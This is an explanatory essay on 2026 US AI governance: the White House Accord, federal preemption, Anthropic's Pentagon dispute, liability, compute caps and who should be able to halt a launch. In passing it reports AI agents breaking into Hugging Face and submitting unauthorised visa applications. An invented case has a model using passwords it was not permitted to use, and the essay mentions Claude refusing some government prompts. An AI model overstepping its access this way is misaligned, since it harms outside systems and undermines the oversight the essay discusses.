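In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, commits each company to four steps:

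1. Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not break into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing them, with reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

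Unlike the rules on release, these steps cover training. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and gives nobody the power to halt anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also provides for no common auditor or standard method of testing, so each company can hire the evaluator it prefers and agree with it on what to test. The signatories promised to meet regularly and develop shared standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

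The board committee's effect will vary by company. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, and the OpenAI Foundation's committee can halt a release. Meta can set up a committee, but Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes that elect its members.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the group will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report to the president.

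The Super Intelligence Force's most useful work may concern incidents. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter covers whether the law should make AI labs tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, as well as the harm that too much regulation could do. Clayton has pointed to risk management at the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as possible models.

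In an interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, Clayton said he wants Americans to know that the government is "the cop on the beat". He cited Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Officials told Anthropic to help the affected bodies and prevent a repeat. Clayton said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. So far, the task force only coordinates and advises, and no law lets it fine a company or stop a model. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, told CNN that the task force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

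The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has more power. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The FTC can force companies to hand over documents and can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive practices. It might have a strong case against a company that falsely told customers it used certain protections. It would be harder for the FTC to act against a company that described a dangerous model honestly.

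### Who wants to override state law

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Technology companies want one national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump tried to remove state rules without a new law. He ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.

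The administration has also lobbied state legislators. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia later defeated a sitting senator in a primary, by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 per cent, and plans to bring the bill back.

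In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the agency has no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's main attempts to do so has been a statute. But lawsuits can lead states to weaken their laws even without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

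The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depends on the association's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The group also asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in 2026, but he signed it. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument about small firms. He said at a debate that inconsistent rules could drive some services out of certain states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). This applies less to frontier AI laws, since a company that spends billions on chips can afford to file similar reports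 in three states.

Both sides also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes candidates who favour strict state rules, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

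Some companies back rules that bind them, as Anthropic did with SB 53. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act, while Meta refused. Support for a rule is weak evidence that a company is giving something up when it already does most of what the rule requires, as with SB 53. Companies may also support a national law because it would replace stricter state ones.

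### Congress after the midterms

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed its three-year freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said later. In July the same two members introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and would stop states from adding duties for them on openness about risk, outside audits and incident reports.

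Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. It would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build better AI. This will test the companies' motives, because the bill would no longer free them from the strictest state laws.

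Nothing described so far in the new bill would let an official stop a model. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to let the government halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, but need 60 senators to end debate on most bills. Trump has said he will not hinder the industry, and overriding a veto would take 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes.

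### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The federal government has used its power most forcefully against limits that an AI company set for itself. The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's ruling for Anthropic, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

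In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on controlling weapons and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

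On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

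Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March, under two different laws. The day after the Pentagon signed them, Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo had called Anthropic hostile, emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

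Courts ruled separately on the two laws. Judge Lin ruled on the one that defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. On 27 August she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that the law gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

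The second law covers the danger that "any person" might manipulate a system. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the government did not have to show bad intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges thought Anthropic's training of Claude could itself restrict military operations. They also decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

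Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposes the request because it sees no legal question of wider importance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

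The Pentagon's side has a serious argument that the armed forces face uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026) makes it in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. The appeals judges had some evidence of this uncertainty. Claude had refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive had questioned its use in an operation. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. By the time of the appeal ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges relied instead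 on Anthropic's control over training and future updates.

The Pentagon could have solved its problem by buying from someone else, since Hegseth himself said that other suppliers had never raised these concerns. The designation also affects contractors that use Claude in their military work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use this law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A company that limits its own product therefore risks losing far more than one contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures, which Judge Lin blocked in part, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, although some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Hegseth and Michael now sit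 on the Super Intelligence Force.

### Licences

Under a licence system, a company would need an agency's permission before training or releasing a powerful model. The company would submit test results and a safety plan, and the agency would run its own checks before deciding. The United States approves new medicines this way. Sam Altman asked the Senate for such an agency in 2023. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal came close to this system. It would have barred companies from deploying an advanced model without taking part in Department of Energy tests, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

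A licence would make a company wait until it has convinced the agency, whereas SB 53 lets the company carry on while a worried official finds a violation and goes to court. The main weakness of licensing is that the agency would have to judge models that even their makers don't fully understand. Without good tests, officials would either approve nearly everything or hold back useful models out of caution. The Pentagon dispute also makes the fear of political misuse more concrete, because officials could quietly punish a critic by delaying its application.

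### Limits on training compute

A government could instead limit the number of calculations that go into a training run. Compute is easier to measure than danger. Suppose a chip usefully performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which is roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it performs about 3.1 × 10²¹. A run of 10²⁶ calculations would then need

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips.

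A company cannot easily hide that many chips or the electricity they use. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent superintelligence, would cap training at 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of what today's leading models use. It would also require monitoring of clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. At the speed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the cap, so smaller clusters would be of little use for evading it.

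The main weakness of a fixed cap is that it loosens as methods improve. If researchers each year find ways to get the same ability from a third as many calculations, a model that needs 10²⁶ today will need about 10²⁵ in two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each cut would catch more ordinary research. A cap, like the EU's threshold, would also leave out the computing a model does while answering questions.

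### Verification and the talks with China

Neither the United States nor China would accept a limit unless it could check that the other was keeping it. Verification would probably start with the chips, since few companies can make the most advanced ones. Each country would declare its large data centres, and inspectors would compare the declared chips with sales records and power use. Software or hardware could then confirm where the chips were and whether they were training a model or running one for customers. This last step is the weakest, because the same chips do both jobs and neither country wants the other to examine its most valuable computers. A secret site could also defeat the scheme if inspectors had missed enough chips at the start.

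Current chip controls show how hard the counting would be. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If each were only as good as an H100, that would be enough for about 27 training runs of 10²⁶ calculations at once. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the department moved to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Leaders of both parties in the House want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud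 providers to verify where its chips are, and a treaty would need similar checks on a larger scale.

Talks between the United States and China are at a much earlier stage. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. China calls the dialogue the China–US AI Dialogue. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. As announced, the dialogue doesn't limit training or give either side a right to inspect the other.

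## Who should hold the power to slow or stop a company?

American officials have no general power to stop a frontier model before its release, and most of the people who can do so work for the company that built it. Anyone who wants a stronger check has to decide who should operate it. The candidates differ in six ways:

- whether they would learn about a danger in time;
- whether they would lose money if the work stopped;
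- whether they could actually stop it;
- whether anyone could remove or overrule them;
- to whom they answer;
- what would happen if the interest they should be checking captured them.

An invented case helps compare the possible holders of this power. Six weeks before a launch, a company's safety team finds that in about 3 of every 100 long tasks, the new model uses passwords it has found but has no permission to use. A repair would take four months and cost $3 billion in lost sales. The team estimates that the unrepaired model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $300 billion of damage to outsiders, of which the company could pay at most $50 billion. The expected damage is $6 billion, but the company's expected share is only $1 billion.

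OpenAI faced a similar choice over GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

### Founders, directors and shareholders

A founder who runs the company could postpone the launch with one email, faster than anyone else on the list could act. The founder would probably also hear about the fault quickly, although OpenAI's leaders did not grasp their staff's warnings before the Hugging Face breach. But a founder has a large personal stake in the $3 billion, and where founders control the votes, nobody can overrule a bad decision.

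An ordinary board can overrule the chief executive, but it may have only one scheduled meeting in six weeks, and the chief executive's staff usually prepare the papers for it. Directors who did hear about the fault would see that a delay would lose $3 billion in sales, more than the $1 billion of expected liability, though they could still choose to wait. To enforce that choice, they might have to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and he was back within five days.

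A nonprofit or trust with a public mission should count the whole $6 billion. OpenAI's safety committee could forbid the launch, while Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the directors, probably too slowly to meet the deadline. But OpenAI's committee is not fully separate from the company. In November 2025, three of its four members also sat on the company's board (Fortune, 2025). Paul Christiano has since joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he says that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and he asks the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee should be judged the same way, because hardly anyone can remove its members if they slowly come to share the company's view.

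Shareholders would probably learn about the fault only if the company told them, and they usually vote once a year. They would bear the $3 billion loss, but a large pension fund might still favour delay because it also owns shares in the hospitals, banks and power companies that the model could damage. At Meta and Anthropic, though, the founders could outvote the fund.

### Employees who report danger

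The safety team has the test results before anyone else. Its members can complain to a manager, go to a regulator or a journalist, or resign. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, chose to resign and warn the public. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he says that releasing models and learning from the results worked well for chatbots, but that agents need backup systems like those in airports and nuclear plants, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wants the government to make that an expectation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026) reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast. His resignation alerted the public, but it also meant OpenAI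 had one fewer person who could notice safety problems.

Fear of losing money can keep people quiet. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

California's SB 53 now protects some AI workers. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and it cannot punish them for telling the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In the invented case, the possible damage far exceeds that level, so a member of the safety team would have a strong claim to protection.

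The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so it might not protect an engineer who maintained the company's servers and spotted the stolen passwords in a log. Federal law protects staff who report that a listed company has misled investors, but that protection wouldn't apply if the company had described a dangerous model honestly. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would close much of this gap by protecting workers across the industry who report AI dangers.

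Companies reasonably worry that employees will be wrong about a danger or leak details that help attackers. A confidential report to an agency with technical staff handles both problems better than a newspaper article would. But a report does not stop a launch. Employees can do that only by collectively refusing to work, and many own shares, which gives them a financial reason not to. OpenAI's staff acted together in 2023, but they did so to bring back their chief executive.

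### Auditors, lawsuits and insurers

An embedded evaluator might see the test results on the same day as the safety team, if the company allowed it. The evaluator could publish a warning or refuse to approve the model, but could not postpone the launch. An auditor that depends on the company's fees may be worse than none, because customers and officials would rely on its approval.

Liability instead leaves the decision with the company and holds it legally responsible for a bad one. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that if experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down".

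Suppose the repair in the invented case would cost $3 billion and cut the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A company that can pay at most $50 billion would reduce its expected liability by only $0.9 billion (1.8 per cent of $50 billion), so it would still gain by launching without the repair. If the law required the company to insure against the full $300 billion, and insurers charged exactly the expected loss, the repair would cut its premium from $6 billion to $0.6 billion. That saving of $5.4 billion would exceed the cost of the repair, so the company would wait without being ordered to.

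Insurers would also want to see the test results before setting a price. In the nineteenth century, companies that insured steam boilers began inspecting them for the same reason. But insurers have no record of past AI disasters from which to calculate a premium, and no private insurer could offer $300 billion of cover. That is more than twice the insured losses from all natural disasters worldwide in 2024, which came to about $137 billion.

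American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power. Each plant's operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that level, so Congress would have to decide how to cover a larger disaster. The AI industry could have a similar fund, but with a low cap, companies could again take risks whose losses fall on other people. A government could instead insure the largest losses itself and charge AI companies a premium.

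Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts use smaller accidents to penalize companies for risking catastrophes. If a model caused $10 million of damage and the evidence showed that its maker had also risked an uninsurable catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for that larger risk. Companies would then pay for recklessness while they still had the money. But juries would have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and they might get it badly wrong.

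Compulsory insurance could also give insurers a veto. If every insurer refused to cover a model, the company could not launch it, and private firms with no public mandate would have made that decision. Voluntary insurance avoids this, but the companies taking the greatest risks could choose not to buy it.

### Governments, courts and an international body

A government could stop the hypothetical launch if a law required the company to report the fault and let an agency impose, say, a 60-day hold. Without the report, officials probably wouldn't learn of the fault until after the launch. Officials don't profit from sales, but they care about tax revenue, military power and staying ahead of China. Voters can remove the politicians who appoint these officials, and judges can strike down their orders.

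A judge can issue an emergency order within days, but only after someone with the right to sue brings evidence of the danger. In the invented case, that would probably be a state attorney general acting on an employee's report. Judges have no stake in the $3 billion and must give reasons that a higher court can review. But they have little technical knowledge, so they might reasonably hesitate to stop a product because of a 2 per cent estimate that the company's own experts dispute.

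OpenAI once wanted an international body to have this power. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would oversee projects above a certain level of capability, and could inspect and test systems and restrict how widely companies used them. The paper also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. But the nuclear agency can only report a country that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency with the same design could warn about a model, but it could not stop the launch if Washington objected.

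The table compares the candidates.

| | Learns in time? | Free of the profit? | Can stop the work? | Who can remove or overrule it? | Answers to | If captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Usually | No | Yes, at once | Often nobody | Shareholders, often mainly themselves | Nobody inside can correct them |
| Ordinary board | If managers tell it | Mostly not | Yes, though staff may resist | Shareholders | Shareholders | It approves whatever managers want |
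| Mission-bound nonprofit or trust | If it has staff and access | Anthropic's trustees yes, OpenAI's Foundation only partly | Directly at OpenAI, indirectly at Anthropic | Very few people, with difficulty | Its mission, and public officials if it is a charity | It makes risky decisions look responsible |
| Shareholders | Rarely | No | Slowly, through the board | Founders with extra votes | Their own investors | They push for speed |
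| Employees | First | No, if they own shares | Only by refusing together | Managers can dismiss them | Their employer | Warnings stop |
| Outside auditors | If they have access | Not if the company pays | No | Whoever hires them | Whoever hires them | The public gets false reassurance |
| Insurers | When they set the premium | They pay for disasters, not delays | Only if insurance is compulsory | Regulators | Their own shareholders | Dangerous models get cheap cover |
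| Elected government | If the law requires reports | Mostly | Yes, if a law gives it the power | Voters and courts | Voters | It favours friends and punishes critics |
| Courts | After somebody sues | Yes | Yes, by order | Higher courts | The law | Unfair rulings can last for years |
| International body | If it has inspectors | Mostly, though member states have interests | Only if its members enforce its decisions | Member states | Member states | One country holds back its rivals |
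| The public directly | Last | Mostly | Slowly, by voting | Later votes and courts | Itself | Rich campaigns sway the vote |

### Who has the right to decide?

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, said in November 2026 that she would do it again. Asked whether he was trustworthy, she replied that we are in trouble if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy (Infobae, *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología*, 2026). She wants different structures that include more people and points of view. Her argument applies equally to a founder everybody admires, who might still change, leave or make an honest mistake. Dario Amodei has himself expressed discomfort with the "overnight" concentration of power in the AI industry (Angelo, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, 2026).

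Toner doesn't want to restrict everything that sounds dangerous. She thinks some people in AI safety underestimate society's ability to adapt. She points out that hundreds of thousands of Americans have the training to make biological weapons, yet attacks are rare. Spreading power more widely could therefore reduce delays as well as add to them.

*Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a plan that needs Altman to say yes is probably the wrong plan, and that the heads of AI companies will probably object loudly to the right ones. A good plan should work without their consent, but their objections are poor evidence that a plan is good, since they would object to a badly designed rule too.

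The best argument for leaving the decision to insiders is that only they understand the model. In the invented case, perhaps a dozen people know what the fault is, and an official could spend most of the six weeks catching up. But the insiders' knowledge only helps them estimate the 2 per cent risk, and whether the public should accept it is a question of values. Outsiders can also learn enough to check the estimate. Courts rely on expert witnesses when they judge surgeons and engineers, and a regulator could consult experts too. Toner says congressional advisers know more about AI than people think.

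Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, worries more about the state. Ball (2026) writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, which gave ordinary people bargaining power. AI could fight, run the bureaucracy and produce the government's revenue, so a state might no longer need its people's consent. A government with the power to slow or stop AI may also want to direct it. Ball proposes setting powers against each other, as the American constitution does, so that neither a state nor a few companies can dominate. He accepts that a small number of serious risks need collective action, but wants that action to be as narrow as possible. Ball was giving his own view, and his employer would benefit from narrow rules, but his argument also counts against letting OpenAI decide alone.

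The law can, to some extent, separate the power to slow or stop a company from the power to direct it. For example, it could let an agency delay a launch for 60 days without letting it tell the company what its model must do. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it would also be wise to withhold the power to slow or stop companies from any agency that buys AI for the armed forces. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief Dario Amodei warns that regulation often backfires, and asks for simple rules that impose the least burden necessary. Common Dreams quotes the opposite view, that companies competing for market share will not slow down and only the federal government has the power to intervene.

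Elections let the public choose who holds this power, but they rarely settle technical questions. Some people therefore propose citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts, discuss the evidence and vote on recommendations. Ireland used one, with 99 citizens and a chair, to consider its ban on abortion. The assembly recommended change in 2017, and 66 per cent of voters approved it in a referendum the next year.

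A citizens' assembly could not meet in time to judge the hypothetical model, but it could decide beforehand how much risk the public would accept, and an agency could then apply that limit to each launch. Because members would be chosen at random, companies would find it hard to lobby them in advance, though whoever chose the expert witnesses would have a lot of influence. A random group of 99 can also differ from the country by about 10 percentage points on any question, so a narrow vote would be weak evidence of what most people think. OpenAI said in a 2023 proposal that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to arrange this.

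In *Principles for the AGI Race*, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders draws a lesson from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs without telling most of Congress. He thinks only an extremely strong reason could justify hiding such a project from legislators. He would also involve people outside the United States when the whole world shares the risk, and measure public opinion directly instead of trusting governments to represent it.

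### What the polls found

Americans' views on the speed of AI hardly changed between Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (February 2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (September 2026), even though the Hugging Face breach came between the two polls. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked what companies should do about AI's speed, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whom people trust to regulate AI.

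| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, American adults | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 American adults | How fast is AI developing in the United States? | Too fast 64%, about right roughly 25%, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026, American adults | What should American AI companies do? | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, keep the current pace 14%, speed up 5% |
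| Navigator Research | Early October 2026, Americans | Which three would you trust most to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of those listed 17% |

The number of people who want to stop AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. Very few Americans wanted to stop it completely in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Two weeks later, 30 per cent chose Quinnipiac's option of stopping only until safety can be evaluated. Most people in the CBS poll also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which conflicts with stopping. When Quinnipiac asked which should come first, 81 per cent put safety ahead of keeping the lead, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

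Outside rules have wide support. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found in June that voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered, though the institute campaigns for such rules.

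People agree much less about who should be in charge. Independent experts came first in Navigator's poll, but fewer than half of respondents chose them, even though each could choose three options. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither political party to handle AI well. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, December 2025) reported that eight in ten registered voters wanted careful development, but that voters agreed little on who should regulate it. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that people most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide on its development, and that technology companies came fourth.

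None of these polls asked who should be able to halt a particular launch, and a person may trust independent experts to set standards without wanting them to overrule an elected government. Opinion abroad also differs from opinion in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports a survey of 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries, conducted between February and May. A median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the European Union. A year earlier, people in a different group of 25 countries tended to trust the European Union most and China least.
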